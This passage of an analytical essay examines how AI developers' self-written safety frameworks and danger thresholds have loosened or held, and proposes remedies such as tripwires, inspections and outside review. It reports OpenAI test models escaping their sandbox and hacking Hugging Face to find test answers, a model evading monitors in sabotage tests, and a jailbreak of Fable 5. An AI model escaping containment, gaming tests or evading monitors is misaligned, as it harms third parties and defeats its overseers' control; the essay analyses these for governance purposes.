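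These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have become so used to better AI that they no longer see any danger. But people could still worry about the general direction of AI while taking little notice of each new model. The polls also can't show whether gradual progress alarmed people or whether accidents and public warnings did. And some people who say they are "somewhat concerned" may think about the subject only when pollsters ask about it.

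Even strong concern might not change much, because people can notice a danger and still be unable or unwilling to act on it. The self-torturer notices everything and still has a reason to turn the dial. The two states in the race game know the exact odds of a disaster and hurry anyway. The night before *Challenger* flew, engineers at the company that made the boosters saw that the forecast was dangerously cold and argued against the launch, but their managers overruled them.

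Members of the public have even less control over a step than those engineers did. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that driving a gas-guzzling car for pleasure does no meaningful harm to the climate in normal circumstances. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) compares his argument with the self-torturer's reasoning. Someone who told a pollster that AI was moving too fast could think the same way about using the latest model the next day. One customer makes almost no difference to a developer's plans, and the model may be very useful. Voters can't easily target a particular step either, since elections are years apart and a developer may release a dozen models between them.

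## Have AI companies' own danger lines held as models improved?

Customers and voters have little control over the next model, but its developer could always decline to build or release it. Several developers have promised to do so under certain conditions, in safety frameworks that they write and publish themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Models have now come close to meeting some of these conditions, so there is evidence of how the companies respond.

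### How a framework is supposed to work

A framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer picks a danger, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon, and describes a level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer must add particular safeguards before releasing the model or, for the worst dangers, before developing it further.

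Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

The arrangement worked at least once. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer be confident that its best models fell short of the ASL-3 threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Without waiting for proof that they had reached it, the company added filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

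### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would stop if it couldn't make the next model safe enough.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, stated in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the promise was binding.

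On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, beginning with what it called a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions well may still be unable to guide an amateur through difficult laboratory work, so the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the end.

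At the recent rate of a new record every seven or eight weeks, about three newer models would have taken the lead by the time a six-month trial finished. If the trial found the tested model dangerous, the result would still be useful because the newer models would probably be at least as dangerous, but a finding of safety would apply only to the outdated model.

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its own doubts weakened that evidence, and American policy had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

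Anthropic's last reason was that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this has not yet happened. It gave up the promise because it expected the drawbacks of keeping it to become too great.

### What Anthropic promises now

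The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff can use. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but the promise depends on competitors. It will wait if it is about to have a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. That wait lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases, it would "strongly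 consider" a pause.

These conditions are hard to meet when the leading companies release models within days of one another and keep their best ones private. They also mean the promise binds Anthropic mainly when it can wait without falling behind.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he was worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold would at least have required Anthropic to announce on a particular day that it had crossed a line, whereas a series of reports can describe steadily rising risk without ever forcing a decision. The reports are much like the temperature record in the climate experiments, and a threshold is like the frozen lake.

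Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and they had doubted that it would ever really pause. They thought that if the company had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, and using the exception would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and report more, as Anthropic did.

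They still worried that a company that admits to an unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release would alarm people less than one that pauses, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and has to bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

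Their defence of Anthropic's honesty is convincing, but if the company was never likely to pause, the line had already failed before February 2026, and the revision only made the failure public.

### A line that is hard to draw

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research. This threshold matters most for the intelligence recursion discussed earlier, in which AI systems design their own successors.

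| Version | What a model must do to cross the line |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower line | fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic |
| March 2025, upper line | dramatically speed up the growth of AI capability |
| February 2026 | compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July 2026 | replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or probably be a large part of the reason that AI progress has doubled in speed |

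The February revision removed the lower line, which models would presumably have reached first. Anthropic had promised that when a model reached this line, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises this, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same information. Anthropic concedes that adding an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible.

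In July, after internal discussion, Anthropic decided that AI assistance would not cross its line if it only offset a slowdown in research. For example, research might have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI assistance doubled it again. Measured progress would not change, even though half of it now depended on AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is reasonable, but if whatever was slowing research then went away, progress could double in speed with no earlier warning from this threshold.

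METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic shows how hard the line is to apply. Its main estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Taken at face value, that is very close to the July threshold. But the estimate was highly uncertain, and the policy requires a doubling of the fastest pace Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A careful person could decide either way on whether the threshold had been met, and under the policy Anthropic makes that decision.

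OpenAI's most serious level for the same danger begins when a model is a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If AI tripled the speed of progress, it would cross Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. It logs the changes, so readers can see whether they tightened or loosened the policy.

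| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone prompts more tests, where it used to trigger stricter safeguards | looser |
| Oct 2024 | Full tests can be six months apart, not three | looser |
| Oct 2024 | New threshold for AI research | stricter |
| Mar 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | looser |
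| Mar 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | stricter |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | looser |
| Feb 2026 | No promise to pause | looser |
| Feb 2026 | Regular Risk Reports | stricter |
| Apr 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside review | stricter |
| Jul 2026 | At least 200 staff, no longer most of the company, see fully unredacted reports | looser |

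These entries are a selection, and some are arguable. For example, Anthropic moved to a six-month testing interval because frequent tests were taking time its teams could have spent designing better ones. But apart from the two new thresholds, the stricter changes concern what the company must disclose and who can check it, while most of the looser changes concern what it must do.

Anthropic gave a sensible reason for nearly every entry, and few of the entries would have made news alone. The change between the 2023 and 2026 versions is much larger, because Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with a promise to report.

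### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it announced it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the new levels describe what a model can do, and a very capable model with good safeguards might pose only a moderate risk.

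Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level, and while it is still developing a model that reaches the Critical level.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards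 that meet a Critical standard.

The first public dispute was about the lower level, High. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had skipped safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the framework required for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could.

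The framework partly supports both sides. The column that lists what OpenAI must do at the High level puts no such condition on the safeguard. The condition appears in the next column, which describes the risk. OpenAI's reading is possible, since a safeguard may be unnecessary when the risk it addresses is absent. But someone who looked up OpenAI's obligations would not have expected the exception.

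### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with its usual safeguards reduced. The models left their isolated test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller share to GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious it was. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

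Several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the definition supported that rating, since the models had worked independently for days, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Peter Wildeford said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

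OpenAI didn't answer the question when Fortune asked. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

Johnson also pointed out a weakness in the experts' case. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", but the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. The framework also leaves room for argument because it doesn't specify how many systems a model must be able to break into to count as "many", or how well defended they must be to count as "hardened".

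Another difficulty is that the definition is about what "a model" can do. OpenAI says that many copies of the models shared their discoveries and divided up the work during the breach, and together did far more than one copy could have. OpenAI wrote the definition before anyone had seen a group of copies behave like this.

The experts' case is strongest on the second route to Critical. The models devised and carried out an attack on another company, Hugging Face, when their only goal was to do well on a test. A sceptic could still deny that Hugging Face was a hardened target or that the methods were new. OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot", but its report doesn't settle whether the internal model was Critical.

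### Four weeks to a release

OpenAI did use the Critical rating soon afterwards, but for its next flagship model, Astra, which had no part in the breach. It had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating for cyberattacks in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published days before the breach. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and confirmed the rating less than a month later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

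| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest run |
| 28 August | restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | released it as GPT-6 Astra |

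The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. When experts examined it, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system using previously unknown flaws. These results answer the doubt Johnson had raised about the earlier models.

Because of the line, OpenAI delayed a major model, isolated its research systems more strictly, and began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could operate tools. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. In tests using requests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,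 2026).

But OpenAI never fully halted. After the two-week pause that followed the breach, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It gave Astra the Critical rating only when it was also ready to declare the safeguards good enough, so the model was never officially both Critical and unsafe. OpenAI may have finished its tests and its safeguards at about the same time, but a company that controls the date of the rating can always delay it until it is ready to approve the safeguards.

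The promise to halt was also weaker than it appears, because it lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. The company could therefore end a halt partly by setting the standard itself. Other parts of the framework require OpenAI to put the safeguards in place, but the company judges whether they are sufficient.

In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition. OpenAI was therefore still working out what a Critical model requires while preparing to release one.

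OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life: isolation during research, behaviour tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use it, and defences against misuse after release. OpenAI applied much less protection to the tests in July.

### Five per cent at a time

Safety claims often compare a new model with an older one. This is useful, but small increases in risk can go unnoticed. If a company may release any model that poses at most 5 per cent more risk than the one before, then after *n* releases the risk can be 1.05ⁿ times the original.

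| Releases | Highest permitted risk, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 2.65 |
| 40 | 7.04 |

Suppose a company's rule allows each model to be 5 per cent riskier than the last, and every release uses the full allowance. After 20 releases, the company will have reached about 2.7 times the original risk without breaking its rule. A fixed limit of 1.5 times the original would have stopped it at the ninth release. Comparing each model with the last does no harm if each has to be safer. A rule requiring 5 per cent less risk each time would cut the risk by almost two-thirds over 20 releases.

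Neither company has a rule as crude as this, but both compare new models with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven main points about GPT-6 Astra, five of which compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on most measures, but Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach, so being safer than Sol is a modest achievement. Astra did worse on one measure. It is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors that OpenAI relies on as a safeguard.

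Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere.

Anthropic can change its safeguards between Risk Reports, and aims to ensure that lasting changes do not "significantly increase" the risk. Several smaller increases could still add up to a significant one. Risk ratings given in words can also change gradually, as numbers can. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk, roughly the danger that its models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was frank about this small change, and the next one could be just as small.

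Competitors can move a company's baseline even when its own models stay the same. If another developer releases a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could then argue for stopping only 60 per cent, because anyone it turned away could use the rival's model. If the rival fell to 20 per cent, OpenAI could argue for 30. The requirement to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst, but the least careful company can still lead others to weaken their safeguards.

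Anthropic may also defend a decision by pointing to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument is a major part of its case, its board and the trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These conditions make the argument harder to use quietly, but it can still keep dangerous models available. If four companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would make little difference, even though withdrawing all four would remove the danger.

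OpenAI defended Astra on the strength of its own safeguards, not with this argument. Anthropic's old footnote was a similar clause, but it started from a high standard that competitors could lower. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if it has a clear lead or others raise theirs.

Both frameworks also contain fixed baselines, against which a model can't seem harmless merely because last month's model was almost as dangerous. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and research assistance against what its staff could do in 2024. Anthropic measures help with new biological weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But these fixed dates apply to what a model can do, and the companies have left themselves more room in deciding how much risk to accept.

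### Evasion, uncertainty or badly placed lines?

A company trying to evade its own rules would probably loosen a line shortly before a model reached it, and some of the timing fits this pattern. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first had to meet that standard. It dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. OpenAI found an exception when GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, and it didn't answer the question about the model behind the breach. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains.

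The timing also has an innocent explanation. Companies have the most reason to review a rule when it is about to apply, and a complete rewrite like Anthropic's must have been under way well before February. Both companies also volunteered information that a company determined to evade its own rules would have kept quiet. OpenAI gave its flagship the worst rating it has and published a long account of an embarrassing failure. Anthropic told the public that it was abandoning its best-known promise and explained why.

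Honest uncertainty explains much of the trouble with the biology tests and the AI research threshold, but it doesn't explain how the companies responded. Anthropic was unsure in 2025 and added the safeguards anyway. OpenAI tightened security in August 2026 when it merely couldn't rule out a Critical rating. Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution, and the precautions were manageable. But Anthropic changed the rule when caution might have meant stopping for an unknown length of time while competitors carried on. Maass's rival behaves in roughly this way, responding to a step only when that would hurt it less than letting the step pass.

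The lines were also badly placed from the start, which probably explains more than either of the other two explanations. Some were too low. Anthropic first chose a level of ability to copy itself and survive alone at which a model would need ASL-3 safeguards, then concluded that this level didn't call for them. Other lines seemed so distant that nobody worked out what to do when a model reached them. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, described the Critical level for cyberattacks as sounding extremely high. A model reached it about 16 months later. Anthropic had left ASL-4 mostly blank, and OpenAI had promised to halt until it had specified safeguards that it had not yet written. Both companies put off the hardest decisions until they had a valuable model waiting and competitors close behind, when they would be most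 tempted to evade a line or take advantage of uncertainty.

Companies had not set lines for some dangers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, but its framework did not require this. The framework had never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had removed its few references to cyberattacks six weeks earlier.

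## What could make a small step provoke a response?

AI companies set their own danger thresholds, then had to decide whether to enforce them just when doing so would hurt the companies most. Strategists had already faced this problem in border disputes. Their remedies make a response harder to avoid, or reduce the harm to the responder enough that even a small step is worth answering.

### Tripwires and booby traps

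Schelling's best-known remedy is the tripwire, a force stationed where an intruder can't advance without hitting it. The few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army. But an attack would have killed many of them, and an American president could not easily have ignored their deaths. With the soldiers there, a limited land grab would have become a war with the United States.

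A tripwire triggers a response only if an adversary crosses it, and Stalin avoided the one formed by the troops in Berlin by closing the roads. Where a defender can't set reliable tripwires, Schelling suggested the equivalent of an occasional booby trap placed at random. A country whose commitments are too vague to enforce in every detail can still earn a reputation for sometimes overreacting.

Suppose each step gains the intruder 1 unit, and a full response would make the intruder lose 20 units and the defender lose 5. If the defender responds to one step in ten, chosen at random, the intruder can expect to lose 2 units for every 1 it gains, so it should stop. The defender loses 0.5 units per step on average, and nothing once the intruder has stopped.

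To carry it out, the defender must lose 5 units over a step that did it little harm, so it will be tempted to let this step go and respond to the next one. Between nuclear powers, a randomly timed attack on a data centre would also be extremely dangerous. Unannounced inspections apply the same idea with a bearable burden. A company that doesn't know which training run an inspector will examine has a reason to follow the rules in all of them. Inspections can also help with drift, because an inspector may find a problem the company hadn't noticed.

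### Denial and cheaper punishments

Maass thinks tripwires depend too much on the defender's willingness to fight afterwards. In 2016 NATO decided to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, and *Salami Tactics* recommends making such forces strong enough to improve the local defences as well as signal a later intervention. Under this approach, called deterrence by denial, a state can also fortify the places most at risk and watch them closely, so that officials aren't caught unprepared, as they were at Baton Rouge and in Crimea. The intruder then has to decide whether to start a fight.

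For steps that succeed anyway, Maass prefers a range of less costly punishments to a threat of war, including sanctions, cyberattacks and a fait accompli of the defender's own elsewhere. In his model, a response that costs 5 units and has a 60 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the present and feared losses exceed 8.3 units. If the response costs 1 unit and has a 30 per cent chance of success, those losses need only exceed 3.3 units. A weak response can therefore deter smaller steps than a strong one if its cost is low enough.

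Maass admits that states tend to use salami tactics where the rival's interests are peripheral, which is also where the rival is least willing to pay for defences in advance. With AI the stakes may be enormous, but nobody knows which step will bring the danger, so people may be just as reluctant to pay for defences early.

### Tripwires for AI capabilities

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses "tripwire" to mean an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need strong and possibly expensive protections. He meant the term for the conditional promises in companies' safety frameworks, which he calls if-then commitments. Three companies had already published detailed frameworks but had explained little about how they chose their thresholds.

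Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for abilities that could arrive fairly soon and do immense damage, such as a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. The protections should also be hard to build, since a developer can simply adopt easy ones straight away. Fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. He proposed six candidates:

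- guiding an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to make far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the hacking operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
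- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it

Claude Mythos Preview arguably had the fifth ability 16 months later.

He paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could realistically run. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Developers could then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass.

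Quick tests are much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of harmless ones pass a quick test. Failing the test would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.3 per cent, but passing would raise it only to about 15 per cent. Anthropic faced this uncertainty when its models began passing the quick biology tests.

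Karnofsky proposed running the limit eval and, if the model passed that too, assuming that it might well have the dangerous ability. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was close to a limit eval, but it took so long that newer models had overtaken the one in the trial.

Later versions of these commitments, including OpenAI's Critical level, have a more basic weakness, which is that a capability tripwire goes off only when someone decides that a model has crossed it. So far, the company that built the model has usually made that decision. An attack on Berlin, by contrast, would have killed American soldiers whether or not the president wanted a crisis. Karnofsky deliberately set aside enforcement and accountability to focus on where the tripwires should go.

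### Rungs below the main line

A developer can also set a lower threshold that a model is expected to reach before the dangerous one. Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help it find and assess less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

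A lower rung gives more warning the further it is below the main line. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a danger depended on that score, a rung seven points below the main line would give about six months' notice. The largest single gain between September 2024 and June 2026 was 6.0 points, so no new record in that period would have jumped from below the rung to above the line. But dangerous skills can improve faster than the overall score, so a real rung might need to be further below the line.

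The objection is that a rung with no consequences may do harm. If models keep crossing it, people may start to treat crossings as routine, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings.

A rung with serious consequences has the opposite problem, because it may catch systems that people already use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

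### Counting from a fixed date

A series of steps may look large even if each one looks small, so a government or company could assess their combined effect at set dates. The nearest existing practice is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. To be effective against gradual drift, each report would have to compare the present risk with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, and end with a decision on whether to continue.

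The toy defender from the first section loses ten units by responding and one by letting a step pass. Suppose it reviews its position after every five steps. If it compares its position with the one at the previous review, it always sees a loss of five units and never responds. If it compares its position with the original one instead, it sees losses of five, ten and then 15 units, and responds at the third review.

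But the response is worth ten units only if it can recover most of the 15, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Therefore, regular reviews will work better if developers keep their recent steps reversible until the next review.

A limit on total risk can also provide a stopping point, which weighing each risk separately does not. If each new model carries an independent 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a government willing to accept 5 per cent in all would allow ten models. At the recent rate of new records, developers would reach that limit in about 17 months. After that, they would have to stop until they could make further models much safer.

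Nobody can measure these risks well enough to keep such an account, and a company that keeps its own account could lower its estimates as it approached the limit. The baseline would also matter less over time. By 2030, few people might care how a model compared with the 2023 baseline, and businesses and hospitals might depend on everything built since. Even so, arguing publicly about the total risk would be better than never estimating it.

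### Letting outsiders decide

A survey at Anthropic in early 2026 shows why a company's own judgement may not be enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests for AI research that the tests could no longer rule out a higher danger level. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its staff whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could do it already. Anthropic questioned the last five again and found that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it.

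The five may well have been mistaken. But Anthropic's account doesn't mention questioning the other 11 again, and checking only the answers that would have triggered stricter rules biases the result. An outside examiner would have had less reason to check only those answers.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants companies to be required to report incidents and someone to be able to investigate the serious ones. He also wants outsiders to see more of how companies use their models internally, and governments to prepare their responses before the next major incident.

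The American government took a step in this direction on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking skills and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Developers could choose to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release.

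The order said that it created no compulsory licensing. An article in Just Security nevertheless described a government benchmark for dangerous hacking skills as a solid foundation for reviewing models. A more sceptical article in the same journal argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible legal basis.

Outside judges have problems too, because they depend on companies for access and often for expertise, and a government may make its decisions for political reasons. The NSA's threshold is also secret, which makes it harder for a developer to stop just short of it, but also harder for a careful developer to know where it is.

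### The order of 12 June

The government acted before the new benchmark was ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model under two names, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreigners from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

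The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The administration said Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it.

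Anthropic disputed the importance of Amazon's finding. It reported that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also said that government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but others could check its claim about weaker models.

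Nothing public suggests that either model had crossed a stated line. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a letter that cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but didn't explain which of those uses the models would enable. The article also doubts that letting a foreigner send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so under a transparent process set out in law. It warns that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

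| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement |
| 26 June | it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | it lifted the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |

Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry standard. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on 26 June that suitable safeguards were in place but he could change the restrictions again. According to Fox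 Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 had raised the record by less than a point. The government responded because someone showed it a specific failure, not because the step was large. In Maass's terms, retaliation also took the government little effort and was almost certain to work, since officials needed only to send a letter and Anthropic could switch off the models the same evening. A similar letter would achieve little against a model that people had already downloaded, or one made in China.

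The order also worked rather like Schelling's booby trap. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had noted what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

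Unpredictability may make developers more cautious, but they still won't know what to be cautious about. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and in October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) set out what was missing. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use such a system to punish one company or favour another. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

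Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each one on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right about weaker models. A shared scale would be useful, but governments should be wary of one written mainly by the companies whose products are being judged.

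### Red lines by the end of 2026

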